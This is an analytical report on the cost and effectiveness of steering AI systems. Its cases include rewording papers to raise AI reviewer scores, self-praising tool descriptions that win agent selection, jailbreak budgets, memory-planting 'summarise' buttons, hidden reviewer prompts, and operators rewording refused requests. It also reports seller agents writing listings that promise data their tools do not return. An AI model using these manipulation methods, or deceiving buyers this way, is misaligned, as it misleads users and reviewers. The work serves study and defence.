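After cosmetic edits, 354 papers (36%) scored higher. About 267 papers would have scored higher on a repeat review without the edits, so only 87 of the rises, or a quarter, exceed the baseline. There were also 57 fewer falls in score than the baseline. A slight improvement in every paper would produce the same pattern, so the number of papers that benefited may not be 87. Because scores often rise on a repeat review anyway, a higher score after editing is weak evidence that the edits caused it.

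The model was especially inconsistent with the review instructions used in this loop. In a separate check with three reviews per paper, a paper's three scores differed in 79% of cases and were more than half a point apart in 20%, on a scale from 1 to 5. Across four open models and five sets of instructions, the corresponding figures were 40.5% and 22.1%. Averaging six reviews, as the abstract-rewording study did, reduces the random variation by a factor of about 2.4.

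Cosmetic edits helped rejected papers more than accepted ones, with 42% of scores rising and 19% falling for rejected papers, compared with 33% and 24% for accepted papers. Allowing the editing model to invent results gave no significant improvement overall. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the added experiments may have contradicted the rest of the paper, or that the model's safety training kept it from making up much evidence.

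### A single rewrite, and why the studies differ

Baumann and colleagues used the smallest budget, about $0.25 for a model to read one AI review of a paper and rewrite the whole text once. They tested 60 randomly chosen ICLR papers with two rewriting models, three reviewers and four sets of instructions. The average score rose by 0.45 points out of ten. Random variation between reviews shouldn't raise the average, because it is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, and the papers weren't chosen for their low scores.

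Baumann and colleagues read five rewrites that had gained at least a point. Most changes concerned style, but one rewrite added an experiment with invented accuracy figures and another added a theorem without a proof. The instructions had asked the rewriter to add missing content. When Hatzel and colleagues removed requests like this from a similar set of instructions, they got the effect size of 0.07 in the table. Invented content may therefore explain some of the 0.45 points, though the two studies also used different models and papers.

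The presentation-only attack by Yang and colleagues edited text throughout each paper for at most eight rounds. Scores rose by 1.21 points on average, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. Edits that changed how the reviewer interpreted the work were more effective than polishing.

| Study | Text edited | Reviews used as feedback | Keeps only better versions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
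| Baumann and colleagues | Whole paper | 1 | No | Average rise of 0.45 out of 10 |
| Hatzel and colleagues | Whole paper | 10 | No | 36% rose, 22% fell |
| Li and colleagues | Abstract | 120 per run | Yes | Significant rise for 38%, best of three runs |
| Kaneko | Abstract | 2,048 | Yes | ICLR-format average from 4.2 to 5.2–6.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | Whole presentation | Several per round, up to 8 rounds | Yes | Average rise of 1.21 out of 10 |

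The studies differ most clearly in whether their methods select among versions of the paper. Hatzel and colleagues' loop keeps an edit even if the next score is lower. In the three studies with the largest gains, the method returns to the best version so far when a change fails, and it averages several reviews before deciding. With a single noisy review per version, it would often pick the wrong one.

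The share of the paper that a method edits seems to matter less. Hatzel and colleagues could edit any part of the text and got a small effect, while rewording only the abstract had a large one. But Hatzel and colleagues' loop made at most ten edits, and a long paper may need more. The journal result does suggest that an abstract has less influence when more text follows it.

Some reviewer models' scores are also easier to raise than others'. Baumann and colleagues' rewrites tended to gain more from GPT reviewers than from Claude, perhaps because GPT models had written them. Yang and colleagues used the same model as attacker and reviewer in their main test, and Kaneko found higher scores when the two matched. Hatzel and colleagues also used one model for both roles but found little gain, so matching alone doesn't produce a large one.

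Different measures of success add to the apparent disagreement. Li and colleagues ignore rises that could easily be chance, so they miss small improvements. Hatzel and colleagues compare one review of the original paper with one of the edited paper and count every change, so they include many rises that have nothing to do with the edits. The choice of papers also matters, because rejected or low-scoring papers have more room to rise. Nobody has varied all these factors one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributes. Most of the reviewers were also smaller or older models, and none was a flagship from late 2026.

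### Whether a clearer text deserves a higher score

A better-written paper should arguably score higher. The ICLR form asks reviewers to rate presentation, including clarity, and a reader who understands an argument can judge it more accurately. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish score-raising edits that make the work better or easier to assess from manipulation, which only changes the AI reviewer's judgment while the evidence supports no more than before. For instance, a rewritten account of earlier research may clarify what is new in a paper or merely make the same contribution look bigger.

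Li and colleagues give two reasons to think their gains did not come from clearer writing. Ratings for soundness and contribution rose more than those for presentation, although no experiment had changed. The most effective abstracts were also slightly less fluent, as measured by how well an older language model could predict their words. The second reason is weak, because a specific sentence is often harder to predict than a vague one and may be clearer. The most effective abstracts also drew on a summary of the full paper, so some may have described the work better than the originals did.

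A more direct reason for concern is that Yang and colleagues' AI reviewers sometimes softened a criticism after the author discussed a limitation at greater length without fixing it. A human reviewer might reasonably give credit for candour, but not treat the problem as solved. The AI reviewers were easier to impress with strengths than to talk out of a criticism, and trying to talk them out of one often backfired.

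AI reviewers may also miss changes that should lower a score. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) broke the logic of published papers, for example by turning a correlation into a causal claim or weakening a result while leaving the conclusion intact. Compared with harmless edits, such as switching between British and American spelling, the faulty logic had no significant effect on the reviews' scores, tone or attention to soundness. If a reviewer responds to framing but overlooks broken arguments, authors have more reason to work on their framing than on their reasoning, even if some of the framing helps readers.

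Baumann and colleagues also object that rewriting makes papers more alike, even when it makes them clearer. Average similarity between the abstracts and introductions of the 60 papers rose by 6.5% after rewriting. If authors all tune their text to the same few models, unusual ways of presenting research may disappear.

None of these studies asked human reviewers to score the edited papers. Li and colleagues define manipulation in terms of expert opinion but assume that rewording an abstract doesn't change a paper's merit. In Kaneko's study, three doctoral students compared 64 abstracts with the originals but didn't judge whether the papers deserved higher scores. They found the tuned abstracts about as faithful and natural as ordinary paraphrases.

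Hatzel and colleagues call for a study in which people review both versions of many papers. The two versions of each paper would need different reviewers, none of whom knew about the edits. The study would also need to be large, because human scores are noisy too. If they have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the study would need about 175 reviews of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.45-point difference.

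If the edits raised the AI scores but left the human scores unchanged, they would be manipulation by Li and colleagues' definition. If they raised both equally, the AI reviewer would be no easier to mislead than the people it assists, but confident framing can sway people too. To tell whether the edits made the paper clearer or only more persuasive, the study could also test whether readers of the edited version understood the method and its limitations more accurately.

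## Tests of getting an AI agent to choose one's tool

A company that makes a weather tool for AI agents, like the shop with the kettle, competes with several rivals offering nearly the same service. Some tool makers charge for each call, so they earn more when agents choose their tool more often, even if the tool itself never changes.

### How an agent picks a tool

An agent usually sees a tool's name, description and list of accepted inputs. Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A developer publishes a server that offers one or more tools, and once a user installs it, the tools' names and descriptions go into the model's input alongside the user's request. Nothing in the protocol ensures that a description matches what the tool does. *Ads for Agents* (2026), which measures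 advertising on such servers, confirmed 101,363 working endpoints.

An agent with access to thousands of tools can't read every description, so the choice is usually made in two steps, which Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*. A retrieval system compares the request with every description and keeps the closest few, often five. The model then picks one of those. Short lists help it choose well. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time when the length of the list varied with the request, and 87.1% when the list always had five tools.

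The order in which tools are listed also affects the choice. When GPT-4.1 could choose between two identical tools, it correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Shuffling the list evens out the effect of order over many requests, but *BiasBusters* (2025) points out that it doesn't remove a model's preference for a particular tool.

### One sentence of self-praise

The figures on list order come from *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which is mainly about tool descriptions. The researchers took 258 requests from a public benchmark, each paired with one suitable tool, and added a second tool that worked identically but had an edited description. They ran every request with the tools in both orders, for 516 cases per edit.

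The best single edit added a sentence saying that the tool was the most effective of its kind and that agents should use it whenever they could. GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of 7.5 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the ratio was 7.8 to 1. Five weaker versions of the sentence gave ratios between 2 and 6. Combining several edits, including claims of popularity and a usage example, raised the ratio to about 12 for GPT-4.1 and 11 for Qwen.

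The single sentence also worked on eight other models. Averaged over all ten, agents correctly used the edited tool in 81.8% of cases and the original in 7.3%. o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, never correctly used the original. Users lost little in these tests, since either tool would have completed the task.

### Ten rounds of 100 requests

A tool maker can copy such a sentence without running any trials. The ToolTweak experiments by Sneh and colleagues show how copying compares with a trial-and-error search. They used 50 real tools, five for each of ten tasks such as weather forecasting and email validation, so an agent with no preference among a task's five tools would pick each one 20% of the time.

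Each search ran for ten rounds of 100 requests, or 1,000 target calls per tool. Before writing a new version, the attacker model received the previous versions and their selection rates, along with some of the requests and the rival tools' descriptions. In the main test, the same model was both agent and attacker.

For comparison, Sneh and colleagues added the same four-sentence passage to each original description. It combined the self-praise from Faghih and colleagues' study with claims about popularity, maintenance and a well-known backer. The table gives average selection rates in percent.

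| Agent's model | Original text | Best version from the search | Fixed passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2 | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.0 | 73.6 | 76.4 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9 | 50.7 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9 | 48.7 | 56.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.9 | 45.9 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 34.0 | 38.1 |

The fixed passage did better than the search on five of the six models, averaging 65% against the search's 56%. Even this comparison favours the search, because its figure is the best of ten measurements on the same 100 requests. Several points of the search's gain may therefore be luck, and averaging over 50 tools doesn't remove this error.

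### What the feedback was worth

Feedback may still be useful for promoting a tool. Sneh and colleagues needed no queries for the fixed passage because Faghih and colleagues had already done the testing. For the self-praise alone, they tried six versions on 516 cases each with two models, or about 6,200 cases in total. Others can now reuse the passage without repeating those tests, as they can with a published jailbreak template.

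Sneh and colleagues also restricted the search by telling the attacker model to keep the text realistic and to choose claims that would survive rewording, while the fixed passage could contain any boast. Most of the search's gain came with the first rewrite, after about 200 calls to the target model. The remaining rounds added as much as 20 percentage points on DeepSeek but much less on most other models.

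*Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) more cleanly compares tool descriptions that a model wrote in one go with descriptions from a search, which kept the versions agents chose most often and developed them further. When the attacker knew the agent's field and its other tools, the search raised success rates on four models from 72–90% to 81–96%, with gains of 4 to 12 percentage points. Without that knowledge, it raised the rate on GPT-4o-mini from 7% to 23% and on Qwen2.5-32B from 26% to 39%. These were the lowest starting rates and the largest gains in the study, so feedback seems to help most when the first guess is poor.

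### Other users' requests as trials

Sneh and colleagues assume that the marketplace provides usage statistics and a sample of requests, so other users' requests can serve as the trials. The price of target calls in the cost formula then drops to zero, but each round lasts until enough requests arrive. With 20 suitable requests a day, ten rounds of 100 requests would take 50 days.

The usage statistics are useful on their own. When Sneh and colleagues showed the attacker model only these statistics and hid the requests and the rival tools, the selection rate on DeepSeek still reached about 60%, compared with just over 80% in the full version. Real statistics would be harder to learn from, even if the marketplace didn't limit them, because a marketplace's traffic comes from many different agents, while the researchers generated their statistics with one model and an unchanging set of rivals.

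Honest tool makers can use the same kind of information. In *AT-AT* (2026), a coding agent searches records of past tool use for recurring failures, then improves the tool's description or code. One edit reaches every agent that calls the tool, so the work is worthwhile whether the maker wants fewer errors or more calls.

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when every seller can see the selection counts. They built markets from ten real tools for Amazon data and ten for Instagram data, and ran each tool beforehand to see which questions it could answer. Each tool had a seller agent that saw all the descriptions and the latest counts, and was told only to get its tool selected more often. The sellers rewrote their descriptions over 19 rounds. In each round, buyer agents answered 360 questions, choosing tools from the descriptions alone. The buyers were current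 products, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol.

All five models that Tang and colleagues used as sellers came to write descriptions promising data that the tools mostly didn't return. Four of them exaggerated only mildly, and buyers answered about as many questions as before. When Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the listings, sellers copied one another until the descriptions were nearly alike. Buyers then chose the first tool in the list for 61% to 79% of questions. Their success on Amazon questions fell from almost 90% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from random choice. Four tools on each platform could answer fewer than a tenth of the questions. No buyer chose them at the start, but they received between 867 and 1,926 of the 7,200 choices in each of these markets.

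The same listings can also affect two agents in opposite ways. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the Amazon listings, Claude Code chose the most capable tool 90% of the time and Codex chose it 8% of the time. A seller who saw only the combined count would have little idea what to change.

### Practising only on surrogate models

A tool maker without usage statistics can practise on a surrogate model. In Shi and colleagues' ToolHijacker attack, the attacker never queries the target agent and doesn't know its model, its retrieval system or its other tools. The attacker invents five requests for a task and pairs each with four made-up rival tools. One half of the tool's description summarises the task so that the retrieval system will find it. The other half is meant to make the agent choose the tool, and is developed by a search in which Llama 3.3 70B serves as both the attacker model, which writes drafts,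 and the surrogate, which tests them. The published settings allow at most about 750 attacker calls and 3,750 surrogate calls per description, and the search ends early if a draft gets the surrogate to choose the tool for all five requests.

Across seven other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent chose the planted tool for 78% to 98% of requests, depending on the model and the collection of tools. In the larger collection, which had more than 9,650 tools, the retrieval system put the planted tool in the top five for 95% of requests. In a test on one task with GPT-4o, the agent chose the tool for 99% of requests with the full description, 63% with only the half meant for selection, and 5% with only the half meant for retrieval. Neither Faghih's nor Sneh's team included a retrieval step, so their results for fixed self-praise apply only to tools already on the shortlist.

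Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, also practise only on Llama 3.3 but aim for text that looks ordinary. They begin with ten variants of a rival's description and test them on five requests, for at most 300 steps. That allows roughly 3,000 surrogate calls, though the average search took only four and a half minutes. They show the attacker model which drafts won and which lost, and also have it try to make the text easy for a language model to predict, a sign of natural prose.

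Dai and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones on lists of ten tools from real MCP servers. The table gives success rates in percent. The unseen models are GPT-5 and three Qwen models. The last column shows how often a language-model-based detector flagged the text.

| Method | Llama 3.3, the surrogate | Average of four unseen models | GPT-5 | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 89 | 84 | 92 | 0 |
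| Shi and colleagues | 75 | 67 | 81 | 85 |
| Mo and colleagues | 73 | 72 | 67 | 0 |
| Tag marking the text as important | 48 | 38 | 43 | 90 |
| Advertising-style rewrite | 43 | 37 | 36 | 0 |

These percentages look better than ToolTweak's partly because the competition was weaker. Most of the ten tools were irrelevant to the request and only one was a real rival, so a plain copy of that rival's description should win about half the time. The last two methods did no better than that. Dai and colleagues' method still won 76% of requests on the surrogate against three suitable rivals, where chance would give 25%.

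Surrogates work less well for some agents than for others. When Sneh and colleagues moved texts from one model to another, the selection rate on DeepSeek averaged around 60% whichever model had written them. The rate on Gemini and Llama was mostly between 20% and 40%, compared with 20% by chance.

### Paraphrasing the descriptions

If boastful wording sways an agent, its operator can have a model rewrite every tool description in neutral language before the agent reads it. Sneh and colleagues tested this defence, using the agent's own model to do the rewriting. The last column gives the results when the attacker ran the search again with the defence switched on. All figures are selection rates in percent.

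| Agent's model | Fixed passage, paraphrased | Search result, paraphrased | Search rerun against paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 30.2 | 48.6 | 59.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 37.5 | 63.3 | 67.9 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 22.7 | 32.7 | 44.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 21.3 | 30.1 | 37.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.7 | 34.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.4 | 27.2 | 34.4 |

Paraphrasing removed most of the fixed passage's effect, and the search now did better on all six models. Feedback is therefore more useful than the earlier results suggested. A stock phrase is enough against an agent that reads descriptions as written, but a search with 1,000 target calls gives an advantage that partly survives rewording, and running the search against the defended agent increases it. Some of that advantage may come from the tools' names, which the search could change and the defence left alone. Names can matter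 a good deal. When two identical tools differed only in having a "1" or a "2" in their names, Qwen 2.5 picked the first 72.6% of the time.

### Filters and other defences

Perplexity filters, which block text that is hard for a language model to predict, work as poorly here as they did against persuasive product listings. In Sneh and colleagues' tests, the manipulated tool descriptions were on average more predictable than the originals, and the two groups' scores overlapped almost completely. The manipulated descriptions were usually much longer, so a filter that combined length with predictability might separate them, though an attacker could respond by writing shorter ones.

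Shi and colleagues set their perplexity filters to flag about 1% of ordinary descriptions. The basic filter flagged none of the 14 descriptions from the search above, and a version that checks short stretches of text flagged one. Two models trained to ignore commands hidden in documents still chose the planted tool for 90% to nearly 100% of requests.

In Dai and colleagues' comparison, a language-model detector flagged 85% of Shi and colleagues' texts but none of Dai and colleagues' own. It flagged so many of Shi and colleagues' texts because they openly tell the agent which tool to choose. Twenty people who ranked descriptions by how suspicious they seemed placed Dai and colleagues' about level with genuine ones. Stricter detection is hard because ordinary tool descriptions already resemble instructions. One detector of hidden commands that Dai and colleagues tried flagged every genuine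 description as malicious.

Mo and colleagues added a rule telling the agent to reject tools that looked suspicious. The rule lowered the success rate of their search by less than 7 percentage points when the attacker knew the agent's field and tools, and by 6 to 22 points when the attacker didn't.

None of these defences checks whether a description is true. A neutral paraphrase of an exaggerated description would still say the tool returns data that it doesn't. Faghih and colleagues propose giving agents a record of how each tool has behaved in past use, collected by a trusted third party or by agents themselves. Tang and colleagues suggest that marketplaces, which can observe their tools running, show which data each tool has actually returned next to its description. Sellers could still write flattering descriptions, but an agent could check them against the record before choosing a tool.

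## The budgets compared

Most of these studies report the number of calls but not their cost. I calculated some of the prices below by applying official rates from late 2026 to the studies' call counts, and I mark these to distinguish them from prices the researchers published.

### The price of 1,000 tool choices

The tool search by Sneh and colleagues has an agent choose a tool 1,000 times. Suppose each choice takes 1,500 input tokens, for the request and five tool definitions, and 50 output tokens. The search then uses 1.5 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens. With prices per million tokens of $P_{in}$ and $P_{out}$, it costs

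$$1.5\,P_{in} + 0.05\,P_{out}$$

The prices for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol come from OpenAI's November price list, *Flagship models*, and the Luna price comes from its September list. The price of Anthropic's leading model comes from the company's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 1,000 choices (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.18 |
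| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $3.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $14.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $14.00 |

The leading models cost 80 times as much as the cheap one, but a tool maker has to run the search on the model that customers' agents use, unless text tuned on Luna also works there. The ten attacker calls add only 36 cents at the leading models' price, if each has 3,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens.

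Reasoning could affect the cost much more. If Astra wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each choice, billed as output, the search would cost $34 instead of $14.

OpenAI takes 40% off eligible background requests that can wait up to eight hours, which would cut the $14 to $8.40. The 100 requests in a round can run together, but each round needs the previous round's result, so ten rounds could take more than three days. Anthropic's September rate card also lists batch processing at half price.

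Prices also fell during the year. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens from July 30. The same search would have cost 36 cents on that model, twice the price on its successor. Both companies cut their top rates from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40 by November, which lowered the cost of the search from $17.50 to $14.

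### The main results in one table

The computed prices in this table range from those at Luna's rates to those at Astra's. They cover only calls to the target model, because the attacker model is often a small open model that the experimenter can run. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Aim and study | What counts as success | Result | Target calls | Attacker calls | Price | Result without a search |
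|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forbidden answer from GPT-5, He and colleagues | A harmful answer within 20 calls | 85% of requests | 7.2 | 7.2 | Computed: $0.01–$0.91 | 33% with up to eight fixed templates |
| Universal jailbreak of Anthropic's filter, Davies and colleagues | One attack that works across many requests | Found | 660,000 | – | Published: $330 | – |
| Higher product rank, Nimase and colleagues | Places gained in a list of ten | 1.6 places | 74 | 37 | Computed: $0.01–$0.90 | 1.1 places from one rewrite, no queries |
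| Better AI review, Li and colleagues | Significant rise in the average score | 38% of papers, best of three runs | 360 | At least 60 | Published: about $3. Computed: $0.53–$42 | No test without queries; one review and one rewrite gained 0.45 points in another study |
| More tool selections, Sneh and colleagues | Average selection rate, starting near 20% | 56% | 1,000 | 10 | Computed: $0.18–$14 | 65% with a copied passage, no queries |
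| More tool selections, Shi and colleagues | Share of requests for which the agent picks the tool | 78–98% | 0 | Up to 750 | – | Same result, since all practice was on a surrogate |

Each computed price depends on an assumed call length. For jailbreaks, it is 500 input tokens and 3,072 output tokens. The output figure is the limit that He and colleagues set for reasoning models, so actual outputs are probably shorter. For rankings, it is 669 input tokens and 169 output tokens, the averages over about 160,000 calls to GPT-4o-mini in Nimase and colleagues' study. For reviews, it is about 12,100 input tokens for the paper and an assumed 500 output tokens.

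The review figure is also too high for anyone who uses caching, a discount for input the provider has recently processed. Caching helps here because six reviews of the same version share the same input. On Astra, it could cut one run of 120 reviews from $14 to about $5.

Current prices don't show how strong current defences are. Steering GPT-5 took an average of seven calls, but steering Astra might take many more, or might not work at all.

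### Why the counts differ so much

Finding the universal jailbreak took about 90,000 times as many calls as getting a single forbidden answer. Much of the difference is presumably due to the filter, which was built to stop such attacks. But a universal jailbreak is also a harder goal, so the ratio doesn't measure the filter's strength alone.

Sellers, authors and tool makers use most of their calls to measure averages, which a jailbreaker doesn't need to do. If a tool maker needed only one selection, a tool selected 20% of the time would get it in about five requests, without any change in wording.

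Feedback helps some searches more than others. If a jailbreak attempt succeeds 1% of the time, learning whether it succeeded yields only 0.08 bit on average. A rank in a list of ten can yield up to 3.3 bits, though noise reduces this. In Nimase and colleagues' tree search, which scored each draft on two shuffled lists, 61% of products reached first place. In the final test on ten orders, no more than about half did, judging by the results for each dataset. A larger test of each draft would have prevented some of these failures, but it would have required more calls.

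Practicing on another model can eliminate calls to the target, as it did for Shi and colleagues, but part of the gain may be lost, as happened when product text moved from Llama to GPT-4o-mini. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) presents LIVE-GEO, a benchmark that publishes rewritten product pages on the open web and has AI search engines rank them under their own retrieval conditions. Across 80 brands and five rewriting strategies, part of the average gain survived, but most gains for individual brands did not. This is a reason for caution about results from a stand-in, such as the one Bagga and colleagues use, because one brand's success there is weak evidence that its page will rise in a live engine.

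### One-off costs and reuse

If someone uses the result of a search *R* times, the average cost per use is

$$m + \frac{D}{R}$$

where *m* is the marginal cost, which recurs with each use, and *D* is the one-off development cost. Davies and colleagues spent months on the attack that cost $330 in queries. Suppose that was 500 hours of work at $50 an hour, or $25,000. One use then costs $25,330, ten uses cost $2,830 each, and a hundred cost $580 each. The labour outweighs the queries until about the 76th use. Banned accounts would add to the marginal cost, and the provider may fix the weakness long before the hundredth use.

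The cost of repeating an attack depends on what can be reused. Someone with a second paper can reuse the program that rewords abstracts but has to pay for a new set of reviews, because each reworded abstract is specific to one paper. Anyone who has a universal jailbreak or the passage of self-praise for tools can reuse the text itself. With the token counts assumed above, Faghih and colleagues' roughly 6,200 tests of that passage's main sentence would cost between $1 and $87 today, but later users would not have to pay for them.

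Sellers can also avoid the cost of a search by using published research. The GPT-4o-mini calls in Nimase and colleagues' study would cost about $24 at Luna's rates and $1,900 at Astra's, and the study also used about 2,000 GPU-hours. A seller who reads the results and applies the best rewriting style needs only one call, which costs about a cent even on Astra.

The number of queries needed to first discover a weakness is a poor guide to how many the next person will need. Defenders who judge a weakness by how hard it was to find can therefore underestimate the risk.

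### Comparisons that don't work

At Astra's rates, the computed price is 91 cents for a forbidden answer and 90 cents for a better product rank, but the similar prices don't mean the two are equally easy to get. The 91 cents is the average spending on a request, which has an 85% chance of producing one harmful answer. The 90 cents buys an average rise of 1.6 places, which may not put the product where shoppers look. Neither result can be converted into points on a review.

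The percentages aren't directly comparable either. The 85% for jailbreaks is the share of requests with at least one success, while the 56% for tools is an average over many choices.

The choice of unit can change the result even when the aim is the same. Sneh and colleagues report the plain selection rate, but also each rise as a share of the largest rise possible. By that second measure, a tool that goes from 20% to 30% scores 12.5%, and one that goes from 70% to 80% scores 33%. Both tools' makers gain ten more calls per hundred requests, so the plain difference is the better measure of revenue.

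The most reliable comparisons are between methods tested on the same target with the same measure of success, such as the search for tool descriptions and the copied passage. Published prices aren't directly comparable with computed ones, because Li and colleagues' $1 per run reflects smaller models, earlier rates and possibly caching.

A method can also be cheap because it does less. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that revises a paper over five rounds of AI review, searching the literature and running new experiments. Each paper takes nine hours and costs about $65, mostly for the experiments and other revision work. For three of the papers in its results, a separate AI reviewer's score rose by 0.6, 2.6 and 1.1 points. Rewording an abstract costs $1 per run and may raise the score by a similar amount, but it fixes none of the paper's weaknesses. If a human reviewer later finds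 them, the author may have gained nothing from the cheaper method.

### When a search pays for itself

For a tool maker who earns money on each call, the number of suitable requests needed to recover the cost of a search is

$$N^{*} = \frac{C}{v\,(S_1 - S_0)}$$

Here *C* is the full cost of the search, *v* is the profit on each additional call, $S_1$ is the selection rate after the search, and $S_0$ is the best rate available without one. If $S_1$ is no higher than $S_0$, the search never recovers its cost.

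OpenAI sells its own web search tool for $10 per 1,000 calls, or one cent per call, excluding tokens. Suppose an independent maker of a similar tool also charges one cent per call and keeps half a cent as profit. The trial-and-error search costs $14 in calls at Astra's rates and $800 in labour, the figure used earlier for two days of programming, or $814 in total.

The right baseline for the search is the copied passage, which reaches a selection rate of 65% for free. The search reaches only 56%, so $S_1 - S_0$ is negative and the search wastes money. Compared with leaving the description alone, which gives a rate of 20%, the search would pay for itself after about 452,000 suitable requests, or after only 7,800 if the program already existed and its labour cost nothing.

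That changes if agents paraphrase descriptions before reading them. In Sneh and colleagues' tests, a search run against such agents averaged 48.5%, compared with 27.5% for the passage. The 21-percentage-point advantage is worth about a tenth of a cent per suitable request, so recovering $814 takes about 775,000 requests, or 78 days at 10,000 a day. If the maker spreads the labour over 100 tools, the cost per tool falls to $22 and is recovered in just over two days.

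These rates come from six older or smaller models, so they illustrate the calculation but don't forecast a real tool's sales. The calculation also assumes that rivals don't change their own descriptions. A rival who copied the new description after a week would cut the gain short, and of the two makers, only the one with 100 tools could afford that.

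## What has been observed in deployed systems

Most documented cases from outside the laboratory show only the finished text, such as a sentence on a web page or in a manuscript. Any earlier drafts stayed with the writer. Misuse of the models themselves is better documented because the company that runs the target model receives the failed requests.

### A sentence planted in an assistant's memory

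A company that wants an AI assistant to recommend it can install a free plugin instead of finding a working prompt by trial and error. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts written to bias an assistant towards a company. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. The links were typically behind a button for summarising a web page. Clicking it opened the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, telling it to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

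Many assistants now keep a memory between conversations, so an instruction like this can affect answers weeks later. The stored instruction is already in place when a customer asks for a kettle, whereas the kettle shop's description has to beat nine rivals each time. But the instruction reaches only people who clicked the button, and they can delete it.

Microsoft traced the practice to a free code package and to website plugins, so a company pays almost nothing to adopt it. Whoever wrote the plugins may have tried many wordings first, in which case the development cost *D* would be spread over every site that uses them, but Microsoft reports only the finished prompts. Some companies used more than one prompt, perhaps to compare versions or perhaps just because they had several pages to promote.

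Anyone can copy these prompts without running a trial, as with the sentence of self-praise that Faghih and colleagues tested on tools. Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how much they changed the assistants' recommendations. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviours. The 50 prompts are therefore good evidence that companies are trying this, but only weak evidence that it works. They also leave out any button whose link never appeared in the email Microsoft examined.

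### Hidden instructions in manuscripts, and tool listings

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 14 institutions contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers. The instructions were one to three sentences long and asked for a positive review. White text or tiny type hid them from human readers. One author defended the practice as a response to reviewers who let AI do their work. The organisers of the ICML conference said that hiding prompts to win a favourable review is scientific misconduct.

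Here too, only the finished text became public. A hidden instruction is easy to condemn once found, because its only purpose is to manipulate the review. But an abstract reworded over 120 practice reviews looks like any other abstract, and the author can run those reviews privately. The known cases may therefore be mostly the crude ones. Wang and colleagues found little evidence of manipulated decisions, but this is weak reassurance because careful rewording would leave little evidence.

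Tool registries also show only a tool's current description, not its earlier drafts. A reader can spot a boast but can't tell whether the developer wrote it on the first try or chose it after a thousand trials. Some developers probably do test descriptions repeatedly, since OpenAI recommends it, but they keep the results to themselves.

### Twelve thousand attempts to extract reasoning

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes the best-documented trial-and-error search outside research settings. An AI lab wanted Claude to reveal its reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers. The lab could then use the reasoning for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic tries to prevent this, so the lab's aim resembled that of a jailbreak, although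 the reasoning isn't dangerous in itself.

The lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Anthropic's safeguards stopped the vast majority, but some succeeded, and the lab used those techniques in a larger campaign. This resembles the candidate screening that Timm and colleagues assume for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic doesn't disclose how many requests succeeded, or whether the lab designed later ones in response to earlier failures.

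The search was probably cheap for an organisation of that kind. At current rates for Anthropic's leading model, 12,000 requests of 500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens each would cost about $530. The same report gives totals for some distillation campaigns, which ranged from about 400,000 exchanges to more than 151 million. A test of 12,000 requests would add 3% to the smallest and less than 0.01% to the largest. As with the universal jailbreak discussed earlier, the cost of finding a technique matters little if the finder can reuse it often enough.

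A large number of prompts isn't always a sign of trial and error. PC Gamer's *Google has published a list of ways AI is currently being used* describes someone sending Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to copy its reasoning abilities. Most of those may have been sent to collect answers with a method that already worked, so the figure can't be compared with the query budgets in jailbreak tests.

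### Rewording a refused request

Other operators made their changes by hand. In a pro-Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic, the operator used Claude to score staff articles partly on political grounds. Claude flagged the political weighting, so the operator described it in neutral terms and kept the scoring. Claude also refused a request from a company selling an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia, identifying a document as political defamation. The company then negotiated milder wording and kept building the platform.

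Both operators saw a refusal, changed the request and tried again, but Anthropic doesn't say how many tries they needed. The two cases suggest that searches can be short in practice when the operator is willing to accept something different from the original request. In the Central African operation, Claude also refused to name real people as militants, and the operator settled for claims from anonymous sources. A laboratory judge would normally count that as a failed attack because the model never fulfilled the original request, but the operator still got material to publish.

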